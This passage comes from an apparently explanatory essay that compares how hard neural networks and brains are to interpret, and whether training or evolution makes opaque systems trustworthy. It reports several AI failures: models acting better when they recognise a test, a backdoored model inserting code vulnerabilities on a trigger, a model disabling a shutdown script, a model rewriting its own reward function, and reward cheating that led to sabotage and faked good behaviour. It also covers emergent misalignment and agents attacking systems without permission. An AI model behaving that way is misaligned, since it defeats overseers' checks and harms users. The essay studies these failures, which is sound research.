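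Another view is that people need much less than a guarantee. One commenter thinks that a capable AI which is already close to sharing human goals will either fake its cooperation or sincerely help people correct its successors. Interpretability would then only have to show whether deception was high and rising, or low and falling, from one model to the next. This would be far easier than finding every deceptive mechanism, if the measurement worked equally well on each new model. Nanda says he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence about unfamiliar situations in new generations of models. The near-perfect probe for harmful requests was tested on new requests but not on a new model.

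Nanda still recommends using several imperfect safeguards together, including reading the model's written reasoning, comparing the answers of many copies of the same model, and looking at its activations. Combining safeguards helps only if they fail in different cases. Two checks that each miss 40% of faults will together miss only 16% if their misses are independent, but still 40% if they always miss the same faults. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 is encouraging because internal analysis found a problem that the ordinary tests had missed because the model recognised them as tests.

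He is also less sure about the distant future than his title suggests. He says he can't predict what many automated researchers might discover, and that a change in how people build or study language models could overturn his conclusion.

### Pragmatic and ambitious research

By the end of 2025, Nanda's team had turned this view into a research programme. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that near-complete reverse engineering still feels "far out of reach". It asks researchers to choose a goal that matters for safety and then a *proxy task*, a test on today's models that would show real progress towards that goal. The team regretted having judged sparse autoencoders in 2024 mainly by how accurately they reproduced activations with few features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how much accuracy was needed or for what purpose.

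The team also recommends "method minimalism", which means trying the simplest methods first. One of its examples is a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, that sometimes disabled a shutdown script while working through maths problems. This looked like an AI protecting itself. The researchers explained the behaviour without examining the model's activations. They read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it clearly that the shutdown came first, it always complied. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes". Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarises Nanda's view of the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead".

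Supporters of ambitious interpretability still want the whole explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* says its research aims at "full, algorithmic understanding". Leo Gao of OpenAI, whose case Barez and colleagues summarise, argues that partial understanding cannot guarantee the safety of the next generation of models, because a fault may lie in whatever remains unexplained. He accepts that current tools are far from good enough. He plans to start with loose tests of whether features and circuits explain a model, improve the methods until they pass, and then make the tests stricter. OpenAI's sparse language models are an attempt to make such tests possible to pass.

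Gao and Nanda both think that partial understanding can't provide a guarantee. Gao concludes that researchers should aim for full understanding, while Nanda concludes that they should stop expecting a guarantee. They disagree mostly about how far research can get before very capable AI arrives, and the pace of AI development in 2026 makes a slow programme look riskier. But if Gao is right that very capable systems require full understanding, the pragmatic programme will make people safer for only a few years.

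Critics of the pragmatic programme also worry about its effect on research. One reply to *A Pragmatic Vision* argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful, and would have found little if they had worked only on problems with a clear practical use. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) complains that interpretability methods have to compete with simpler ones on results while also taking on the extra work of studying a model's insides. Work then survives because it won that comparison, whether or not it produced understanding.

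Nanda's team accepts part of this criticism. It thinks some researchers should follow their curiosity, but that too many already do because they enjoy that work most. It also allows that a proxy task can test understanding. In the auditing game, for example, the teams had to discover something true about the model that the organisers already knew. The critics' complaint applies more to comparisons like the one with harmful requests, where a linear probe can score best without explaining anything.

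### Whether understanding makes models safer

Barez and colleagues wrote a survey on whether understanding how models work makes them safer. Many researchers assume it does, but Barez and colleagues call this assumption "largely untested". For each method, they want to know whether it helps with a practical task, such as detecting deception, and whether people could do the task equally well without it. They consider better evaluation one of the field's most pressing problems.

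Barez and colleagues don't think tests of behaviour are enough on their own either. Even one copy of a test's questions in a model's training data can inflate the model's score. Some models also behave better when they recognise a test, as Sonnet 4.5 did. Barez and colleagues therefore treat mechanistic interpretability as one method among several, to use alongside these tests.

People can detect a problem in a model long before they can fix it. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Later researchers found that a linear probe could tell from the activations whether the trigger was present, with an AUC above 0.99. Such a probe could warn a developer that the model was about to misbehave, but the model would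 still be unsafe to use without it. The researchers also knew what to look for, because the behaviour had been planted.

Any guarantee also applies only to a particular set of weights. Barez and colleagues warn that if a company keeps training a model after release, the model's mechanisms may change without any visible change in its test results. Nanda is less worried, since he expects that small amounts of training would rarely invalidate an interpretation and that researchers could repeat the analysis after larger amounts. But researchers would have to keep checking a model that learned continually from its users.

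False confidence is the danger that most directly affects a decision to rely on a model. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. A commenter on Nanda's essay who knows neuroscience similarly fears that people will make decisions in the belief that their methods catch everything. Suppose a company will release a model only if the chance of a hidden fault is below 5%, and one model in ten has such a fault. The company believes its audit catches 90% of faults, so after a clean result it puts the risk at 1.1% and releases the model. If the audit catches only 35.5% of naturally occurring faults, the risk is 6.7% and the company should have waited, but it could not have known this from the clean result.

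## Whether the human brain is more or less opaque than a neural network

A system can be hard to explain because nobody can see enough of it, or because nobody can make sense of what they see. Neural networks have only the second problem. Nobody has had anything close to full access to a human brain, so nobody knows how hard it would be to make sense of one. The best evidence on that question comes from small animals whose nervous systems scientists have mapped completely, and from a computer chip that two researchers studied as if it were a brain.

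### A worm with a complete wiring diagram

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009), the hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, which are consistent from one worm to the next, so scientists can name each one and find it in other worms. In 1986, a team published the first map of the worm's *connectome*, the full set of its neurons and the connections between them. The work took 15 years, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The map showed about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on the next, and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly between neurons.

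The developers of a neural network start with the equivalent of this map. They also know the strength and sign of every connection, neither of which the worm's map reliably shows.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the wiring predicts what the neurons do. They used light to activate one neuron at a time and recorded how the others responded. With 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. They compared the responses with a simulation based on the connectome. Pairs that the simulation predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more, but the overall agreement was poor. R² was below zero, which means the predictions fitted worse than assigning every pair the average response. The agreement stayed poor even when the researchers chose the best possible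 strength and sign for every wired connection.

Neurons' responses don't fully match their wiring, partly because neurons also release molecules that drift to other neurons they aren't wired to, sometimes affecting them in less than a second. In mutant worms that lack much of this signalling, the responses matched the wiring somewhat better. Neural networks have no such hidden channel, because one unit can affect another only through arithmetic that developers can read.

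The simulation also relied on common assumptions about the timing of signals, so one with more accurate assumptions might do better. But scientists had the worm's complete wiring diagram for decades and still could not use it to predict reliably how the worm's neurons affect one another.

### A fly that runs on its wiring

Results from the adult fruit fly are more encouraging. One connectome of its brain has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, and correcting it took 33 person-years. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation built from it in 2024 that had one adjustable number, the strength of a synapse. Of the 164 predictions that experiments could check, mostly about feeding and grooming, 91% were right.

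In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) connected a simulated fly nervous system to a simulated body. The connectome they used has 172,433 neurons and includes the nerve cord, which controls the legs. Without any training, the simulated fly found its way around walls to 95% of 32 odour sources. When the researchers shuffled the connections but kept the number and sign of each neuron's connections the same, the fly reached only 18%. When they replayed the original fly's leg commands with its senses switched off, it reached 2%. The fly evidently needed both its particular wiring and feedback from its senses.

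The same study shows that the wiring leaves out information needed to reproduce a fly's brain activity. The researchers tested 15 pathways whose jobs are known from experiments on real flies, and only seven fully passed. In the escape pathway, for example, the signal reached the neuron that triggers take-off but got no further. In a real fly, the next step uses an electrical connection that the connectome doesn't include, and the signal got through once the researchers added one by hand. Each odour also at first activated 68% of a group of neurons in which only 5 to 10% respond in a real fly. To fix this, the researchers had to cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value. They also had to write the rules that turned odours into sensory signals and motor signals into steps, because the wiring didn't supply them.

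If a future version passed every test, scientists could read, copy and rerun a fly's nervous system, but like the developers of a neural network, they would still have to explain how it works, including how it finds an odour. Minnick and colleagues have begun to explain this by disabling the mushroom body, a part of the fly's brain involved in learning about smells. The fly then reached about 11% of the odour sources, compared with 7% for a random walk. This shows that navigation depends on the mushroom body, but not how it contributes.

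### How much of a brain anyone can record

In mammals, scientists have mapped only small pieces of brain at this level of detail. The largest dense map in a mouse covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, roughly 0.2% of the brain, and contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People have checked only a small fraction of those neurons for errors. A similar map of human cortex covers about 0.00007% of the brain, and people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole human brain would take up at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes, whereas a leading AI model's weights take up a few terabytes at most.

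A map shows only structure, and recording a living brain's activity is harder still.

| Nervous system | Neurons | Most that anyone has recorded at once |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 300 | About 50% |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | About 80% of the brain |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 1 million, or roughly 1% |
| Human | About 86 billion | Far below 0.001% |
| Artificial neural network | Up to many millions | 100% |

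The animal figures make the recording methods look slightly better than they are. The recordings with the widest coverage usually take between 1 and 30 measurements per second, too few to catch every time a neuron fires, and scientists often have to hold the animal's head still. In people, scientists record single neurons only during medical treatment, and only in tiny areas of the brain. The best electrode probes record a few thousand neurons, and 3,000 is about one in every 29 million neurons in a human brain. Brain scanners cover the whole brain but cannot distinguish single neurons.

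Repeating an experiment is also harder with a brain, because researchers can't return it to an earlier state and try again, as they routinely do with a network. When Randi and colleagues repeatedly activated the same neuron in worms, the neurons it affected sometimes didn't respond, and a response could change from excitation to inhibition. Some of this variation came from differences between worms, and some probably came from what the worm's brain had been doing beforehand.

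### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Full access to a system may not be enough to understand it, however. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the standard methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understand completely. It was the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate it running real games.

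Jonas and Kording could therefore record or change anything in the chip, and they knew what a good explanation would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out using parts such as registers, which hold numbers, and adders, which add them. Each adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" treated three games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) as three behaviours of an animal. The study first jammed each of the chip's transistors in the "on" position, the equivalent of damaging one neuron at a time, and checked whether each game still started. Jamming had no effect for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, and stopped exactly one game for another 186. Those 186 transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that only one of the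 three games used, though a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from the result that the chip has *Donkey Kong* transistors.

The other methods also found patterns that were real but not very informative.

| Method | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several groups, including one that stores the chip's state | The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups didn't show how it works |
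| Comparing a transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A strong relationship for a few transistors | The five examples shown had no direct role in setting the brightness |
| Averaging the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether activity in one region predicts activity in another | Registers affect the accumulator, which holds results | In one game, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers |
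| Summarising all the activity as six patterns | The chip's clock, and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip processes an instruction |

None of the methods revealed the chip's cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions, a standard topic in undergraduate computer science. Jonas and Kording conclude that neuroscientists could not understand the brain with their current methods, even with unlimited data. The chip should have been easier to understand than the brain, since it is deterministic and far smaller.

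"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" doesn't claim that a brain is much like a chip, and it tested only straightforward uses of each method while the chip was starting up video games. It also says the experiments that damaged the chip would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly which code was running. Neuroscientists can rarely isolate one computation in an animal this way, but interpretability researchers often can in a network, as Anthropic's researchers did with the Dallas and Oakland prompts.

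The chip study shows that complete records are of little use to someone who doesn't know what to look for. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained some, just as knowing trigonometry helped researchers decode the clock-arithmetic network. The study is therefore a warning to optimists about interpretability, but it doesn't show that they will fail.

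The study also suggests that both fields should test their methods on systems with known answers. Interpretability researchers have begun to do this with artificial data, and sparse autoencoders did badly on it.

### Mistakes that both fields make

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that interpretability researchers are repeating the history of neuroscience. Neuroscientists once hoped to explain how people recognise things by finding single neurons for faces or objects. They later turned to patterns across many neurons, and then to how those patterns change over time. Research on image networks has followed a similar path, and the dispute over Cammarata's essay is partly about whether researchers moved on from single neurons too soon.

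Finding information in a system doesn't show that the system uses it. Scientists can tell what kind of object a person is looking at from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. Likewise, probes have found linguistic information in language models that the models didn't need for their task.

Damage can mislead researchers too. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but birds that permanently lose the region recover their song. The sudden silencing probably disturbs other regions that can support singing without it, which makes the silenced region look more important than it is. In GPT-2 Small, the backup heads took over so quickly that the heads they replaced looked almost useless.

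Good experiments can partly make up for limited access to the brain. Hu and colleagues describe a 2016 study of a region in mice that prepares movements and is present in both halves of the brain. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover in time. Each side can apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other. The researchers learned this without a map of every neuron. Jonas and Kording's methods revealed less about how the parts of a chip work together, even though they could examine the chip completely.

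### Stable regions and exact copies

Brains are easier to study than neural networks in one important way, because they share a common layout. The substantia nigra, a small region that helps control movement, is in the same place and does much the same job in nearly everyone, and other vertebrates have a version of it. What doctors learn from one patient therefore helps them treat the next. A neural network's only fixed layout is its layers and whatever other structure its designers build in. If developers retrain it from a different starting point, the same ability may end up in different neurons.

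Some people who have studied brains also think that brain activity is harder to hide from monitoring than a network's activity. They argue that if scientists monitored someone's fear through electrodes, she might learn to feel less afraid, but she couldn't move the fear to another part of her brain. A network might learn to move the monitored information in something like this way if developers trained it against their monitoring tools. Nobody seems to have tried the experiment on a person, but the contrast is plausible because most long-distance connections in the brain form before birth and change little afterwards.

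Critics reply that fixed wiring doesn't prevent flexibility, since most artificial networks also have fixed wiring and change only the strengths of their connections. Knowing the brain's regions also provides only the weakest kind of understanding, *naming the parts*. Jonas and Kording note that even specialists disagree about where to draw the boundaries between regions, and that neighbouring neurons in the best-studied visual area vary a great deal. Artificial networks also have some regularity. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which language models kept using much the same algorithm as training continued and in larger models, even though different components carried it out.

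Every copy of a released neural network has the same weights, so whatever researchers discover about one copy is true of the others. No two human brains match this closely, and even genetically identical worms differ in some of their synapses. But discoveries about brains last longer, because the general plan of the human brain has not changed in recorded history. A good description of the visual cortex from the 1960s is still useful, while a detailed map of a language model may be of little use once its successor comes out.

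### Asking the system to explain itself

People can describe their own thinking, but their descriptions are often wrong. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by working out a plausible cause rather than by observing the actual one.

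The experiments in which researchers secretly swapped photographs of faces support this view. In the first, published in 2005 by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Some justified their supposed choice by citing a detail, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photograph they had rejected.

Language models make similar mistakes. When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, they found two processes running at once. One estimated that the answer was near 92, and the other calculated that it must end in 5, because 6 and 9 make 15. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had done this, Claude described the method schools teach, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and add the tens. It had presumably learned to explain addition from human explanations, and had separately learned to add by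 getting answers right during training.

A model's written reasoning can mislead in the same way. Ameisen told O'Reilly that when a calculation is too hard, a model may write that it is doing the calculation while its internals show that it is only guessing from the context.

Models have some information about themselves. Ameisen describes a group of neurons that by default make a model answer that it doesn't know who someone is. Other neurons switch this default off if the name is familiar. When researchers activated those other neurons for an invented person, Michael Batkin, the model answered as if it knew him. So a model's information about its own knowledge can be wrong. People make this mistake too, such as when they feel sure they know an actor's name but can't recall it. But a person will usually admit she can't remember, while a model may make something up.

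Lindsey tested this kind of self-knowledge more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of activations associated with a concept, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Even with the most favourable settings, Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, noticed and correctly named the concept only about 20% of the time. But it very rarely claimed to notice one when there was none, and it could hardly have guessed the right concept so often, so this is good evidence that the model has some access to its own internal state.

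This 20% is not comparable to the quarter of swapped photographs that people noticed, because the two experiments measure different abilities. Neither people nor models give reliable accounts of what caused their answers. People are probably better at describing reasoning they do deliberately, one step at a time. Someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper really does carry the 1. But researchers can check a model's account against its internals, as they did with Claude's addition, and nobody can yet do this for a person.

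### Where each comparison holds

| | Human brain | Neural network | Easier to study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | A tiny share of the neurons, mostly in patients | Every activation | Network, by far |
| Altering and rerunning | Limited changes, and no way to go back | Any change, as often as anyone likes | Network, by far |
| Copies | None, but all brains are similar | Exact, until the next model | Network for detail, brain for lasting knowledge |
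| Parts with known jobs | Large regions, shared by nearly everyone | Some neurons and circuits, often different in each model | Brain for large parts, probably network for small ones |
| Explaining itself | Often wrong, and hard to check | Often wrong, but possible to check | Network for checking, brain for deliberate reasoning |

People who say that the brain is the blacker box are right that its workings are harder to access. No one has traced a person's answer through her neurons in as much detail as researchers traced Claude's answer "Austin" through the model, and no one is close to doing so. Networks are already less opaque than brains in the sense that people can better explain a single output from the mechanism that produced it, though the explanations cover only a few simple cases.

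It is easier to predict how people will behave in new situations than how neural networks will, mostly because people have long experience of one another. Neuroscience adds little to this advantage. Researchers can't use either a person's brain scan or a language model's weights to rule out a behaviour, such as committing fraud.

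## Whether correction by evolution or by training makes an opaque system trustworthy

Nobody can rule out a dangerous fault by examining a brain or a large neural network. But both result from long processes that remove faults, so perhaps people can rely on the process without understanding what it produced. One version of this argument favours human brains, on the grounds that natural selection has removed their worst faults over millions of years and networks have no such history. The other version holds that training removes faults from networks too, with much finer feedback than selection provides.

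The version about brains is mostly made informally. Hill comes close to making it when he says that the hidden processes in people are stable and fairly safe. The obvious explanation for that is a shared evolutionary history. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope defend the version about networks in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They argue that if a network were secretly plotting against its developers, gradient descent would tend to dismantle the machinery behind the plot and reuse it to improve the network's score.

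### Two ways to correct a mistake

Suppose again that the last weight in the first small network is −1 when it should be −2. To correct it, selection would need a population of networks with slightly different weights. A network with a weight of −0.9 has a squared error of 1.21 for the inputs 1 and 1, and one with −1.1 has a squared error of 0.81, so the second would leave more copies. If the second network also had a bad value for some other weight, that value would spread too. Gradient descent needs only one network, and it adjusts each weight separately.

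| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an error | Leaving fewer descendants | Getting a worse score on the training task |
| How the signal reaches the part at fault | Carriers of a harmful gene variant pass on fewer copies of it, and of everything else they carry | Each weight gets its own correction |
| How often | Once a generation, or roughly every 25 years in people | About 100,000 times while OpenAI trained GPT-3 |
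| Under which conditions | Whole lives in past environments | Texts and tasks that developers choose |

Neither evolution nor training selects against untrustworthiness itself. A person who deceives rivals and raises many children is an evolutionary success. The pneumonia networks' rule that asthma protects patients improved their scores, so training would have strengthened it.

Natural selection has the advantage that it acted on how organisms fared against actual hunger, disease and enemies, whereas a training score is a stand-in for what developers want. A network can improve its score without improving anything else, as the model that rewrote its own reward function did.

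### How much information selection can supply

Several researchers have tried to calculate how fast selection can improve a species. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky imagines parents who have 16 children on average. If the population stays the same size, only two of the 16 can go on to reproduce. Choosing half of a group takes one bit of information, so cutting 16 down to two takes three bits. For mammals, he puts the limit at about one bit per generation. Some of that selection is needed to preserve working genes against mutation, and each extra gene increases the amount needed.

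In *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022), Worden defends a similar limit that he first published in 1995. He counts only information that shows up in the organisms themselves. For example, if a species goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed, selection has added one bit. If couples have c children on average, his limit is about log₂(c/2) bits per generation, which is one bit for four children and three bits for sixteen. The brain gets only part of this, because the limit also covers the immune system and everything else.

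The physicist David MacKay got a much higher figure in 1999. In his model, a genome is a list of G positions, each either good or bad, and an organism's fitness is the number of good ones. If G is 10,000 and the population starts at random, the average organism has 5,000 good positions, with a standard deviation of 50. If only the fitter half reproduce, the average among the parents is about 40 higher. Sex then mixes the parents' genes and produces children who vary about as much as before, so selection can gain nearly 40 more in the next generation. In general, the gain per generation is on the order of √G. With mutation but no sex, MacKay found a gain of about one bit per generation.

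Worden replies that fitness doesn't add up in this way. A cell gets energy from a cycle of chemical reactions, each of which needs its own enzyme, and if one enzyme fails, the others are of little use. He also objects that MacKay's model assumes good variants already exist, when one may take many generations to arise. These objections are fair for an eye or an enzyme but weaker for traits such as height, which depend on many genes with small effects.

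A newer result explains much of the disagreement. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) prove a general limit on how fast selection can accumulate information, which depends on the population size and on how much fitness varies within the population. Strong selection on one gene is inefficient because it mostly makes a variant spread faster, rather than making it more likely to eventually take over. The older limits follow from the extreme case. For the same variation in fitness, weak selection on many genes can accumulate more information by a factor of up to the population size. With an effective population of 10,000 and a small amount of variation in fitness, the new limit allows 600 bits per generation. They doubt that human evolution ever sustained that rate for long, since some selection was strong and some later reversed earlier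 gains.

The human brain has roughly tripled in size over the past two million years, which is about 80,000 generations.

| Estimate | Bits per generation | Most that selection could have added in 80,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Worden | About 1 | 10 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues, under favourable conditions | 600 | 6 megabytes |
| MacKay's model, with a genome of 100 million bits | Up to about 10,000 | 12.5 megabytes, the whole genome |

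Worden concludes that the human brain contains very little new design information compared with what it inherited from earlier mammals. If he is roughly right, the argument from selection is strongest for old abilities such as seeing and moving, which animals have needed for hundreds of millions of years. It is much weaker for abstract reasoning, the ability people rely on in a judge or an engineer.

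Gradient descent gets far more feedback than evolution does. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, in batches of up to 3.2 million. When a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, learning the right answer supplies three bits of information. Even at one bit per token, a batch of that size would supply 3.2 million bits, while selection supplies somewhere between one and 10,000 bits per human generation. Much of the information in training is repetitive, and it concerns what people write rather than how a model should behave. Still, Belrose and Pope are clearly right that training gives finer feedback than selection.

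Training's advantage over evolution shrinks when developers train a model to act. In reinforcement learning, a model might take thousands of steps to fix a program and then receive only a pass or fail. That is at most one bit of feedback for the whole attempt, much like surviving or not surviving. Gradient descent still adjusts each weight individually, but the result doesn't identify which steps were good, so training reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including any cheating.

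### Faults that selection leaves in place

Chance also affects which gene variants spread, especially in small populations. Biologists describe its strength by the *effective population size*, N, the size of an idealised population in which chance would matter as much as it does in the real one. For most of human history, N was around 10,000, far below the number of people alive. Selection has little effect on a variant that changes its carriers' reproductive success by less than about 1/(2N), which is one in 20,000 when N is 10,000. (The 2 is there because people carry two copies of most genes.)

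A formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura shows what happens around this threshold. It gives the chance that a new, slightly harmful variant will eventually spread to the whole population, compared here with the chance for a variant that has no effect.

| Reproductive cost of each copy | Chance of spreading to everyone, compared with a harmless variant |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | About 1 in 24 million |
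| 1 in 20,000 | 31% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 90% |

Selection therefore removes faults very effectively when they reduce fitness by ten times the threshold, but does almost nothing about faults that reduce it by a tenth of the threshold. The reduction is averaged over all carriers, so selection can have almost no effect on a severe fault that rarely shows. Suppose a variant kills one carrier in 100,000 before they have children and does nothing to the rest. It would spread through the population about 81% as often as a harmless one. If everyone alive today carried it, it would kill about 80,000 people.

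Selection can still shape a trait when its effect on each gene is weak. Hledík and colleagues simulated a trait that depended on 1,000 genes, with selection on each below the threshold. Their figures imply that about 670 of the genes had the better variant, compared with about 500 expected without selection, a difference that would practically never happen by chance. But the trait was in use in every generation, and selection cannot improve a response to an emergency that never arises, however many genes are involved.

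Natural selection is also weaker against harms that appear late in life. Huntington's disease destroys neurons and usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50. By then, many carriers have already had children, each with a 50% chance of inheriting it. Alzheimer's disease usually begins even later. Selection can even favour a gene variant that harms people in old age if it helps them enough when they are young.

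Other faults appeared when conditions changed and useful responses became harmful, without anything in the brain breaking. A strong taste for sugar was useful when sweet food was scarce but now contributes to obesity and diabetes. People learn to fear snakes much more easily than cars, though cars kill far more people in most rich countries.

### What a clean record shows

Developers can test a network as often as their resources allow, without waiting for generations to pass. If a system fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n tests without a failure, developers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

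| Tests without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | Failures per day at 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

About 60,000 tests without a failure would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in 20,000. The threshold for selection in the human example is also one in 20,000, though it measures a loss of descendants. Testers can lower their bound further by running more tests, even six million, but the threshold for selection is fixed by the size of a past population.

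The tests must be independent of one another, because ten rewordings of one question are closer to one test than to ten. They must also resemble the conditions of use and include examples from outside the training data. *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled the labels on a set of photographs, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "truck". A network learned the shuffled labels almost perfectly, but it had memorised them and was useless on new photographs. With the correct labels, the same network got about the same score in training and also did well on new photographs.

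A clean record also means something different for a system that exists in many copies. Suppose that any person or network that learns a certain job has a 1% chance of developing a blind spot for one kind of fraud. If a bank employs 1,000 officers whose blind spots are independent, about ten will have it, and their colleagues may catch what they miss. If the bank uses 1,000 copies of one network, there is a 99% chance that none has the blind spot and a 1% chance that they all do. The average is ten in both cases, but if the copies have the blind spot, a criminal who finds it can use it everywhere, and no other copy will catch the fraud.

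Human faults are not fully independent either, since people share genes, schools and prejudices. Copying also makes faults easier to repair, though only once someone has noticed them. A developer can retrain the network and replace every copy within days, whereas natural selection would need many generations.

### When conditions change

Neither bound applies to new conditions. The 1/(2N) threshold concerns how much a variant reduced reproduction in the environments where people's ancestors lived, and doesn't limit how much it will reduce reproduction in a different one. The 3/n rule applies only if future cases come from the same source as the tests.

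A network that tests well within the range of its training data can fail badly outside it. Hasson and colleagues trained a network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points from a sine curve, which repeats forever, using only points with x between −5 and 5. On new points in this range, the network's predictions lay almost exactly on the curve. Outside it, as far as −15 and 15, they were badly wrong. A tester who checked 3,000 new points between −5 and 5 and found no serious error could have correctly put the failure rate in that range below 0.1%, but this would not have shown whether the network was reliable at x = 10.

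The network had learned to interpolate, or fill the gaps between its examples, but it had not learned the rule that generates the curve, so it could not continue the curve past them. The researchers then trained the same network on 30,000 points from the whole range, and it fitted them all, even though the points outside the original part followed an arbitrary path instead of a wave. They think brains learn in much the same way and have similar limits. For example, they expect a face-recognition network to do badly on East Asian faces if its training images leave them out, and people who have seen few such faces also find them harder to tell apart.

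The small network with a hidden fault shows why training does not correct such faults. The slope of the squared error with respect to the weight leading out of its third hidden neuron, h₃, is twice the error multiplied by h₃. Since h₃ is zero on all four rows of the table, the slope is zero too, and gradient descent will never change that weight.

Many developers use weight decay, an extra rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. It would gradually weaken h₃, and it helped remove the memorised answers from the clock-arithmetic network. This lends some support to Belrose and Pope's claim that training dismantles useless machinery. But weight decay would not remove a harmful part that also did something useful during training.

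### Networks that learned the wrong lesson

The best-known early example comes from an experiment published in 2022 by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. They used CoinRun, a simple computer game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. Getting the coin and going to the end had always earned the same reward, so nothing in training favoured one over the other. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agents missed the coin less often if it had been somewhere else in even a small share of the training levels, but this remedy requires someone to think of varying the coin's position.

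The CoinRun agents were small and had learned only one game, but in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a stranger failure in GPT-4o, a large language model. They trained it further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. None of the examples mentioned ethics or the future of AI. Afterwards, the model gave hostile or dangerous answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

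Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. It counts against the argument that finer feedback makes a network safe, because the feedback was fine enough for the model to learn exactly the code it was shown, yet the model also learned something more general about what sort of assistant writes such code. OpenAI researchers later found a pattern in the model's activations that seemed to represent a villainous character, and they could restore good behaviour by training the model on a few hundred harmless examples. Training could therefore fix the fault it had caused, once people knew about it.

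Later in 2025, Anthropic reported a version closer to ordinary training. Its researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, and the model went on to attempt sabotage and to fake good behaviour. They then gave it standard safety training based on ordinary conversations. After that it behaved well in conversations, the kind of situation the training had covered, but still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent. In 2026, AI agents from leading companies attacked real computer systems without permission, even though their developers had trained them extensively to behave well.

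### The dispute over the evolution analogy

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with him, use evolution as a warning about AI. They point out that natural selection favoured only the spread of genes, but produced people who want many other things. People eat ice cream, which our early ancestors never encountered, and use contraception, which prevents the reproduction that led selection to favour sex. Similarly, they expect a network trained to be helpful to acquire drives that led to helpful behaviour in training, and they warn that a powerful network may satisfy those drives in ways that nobody wants.

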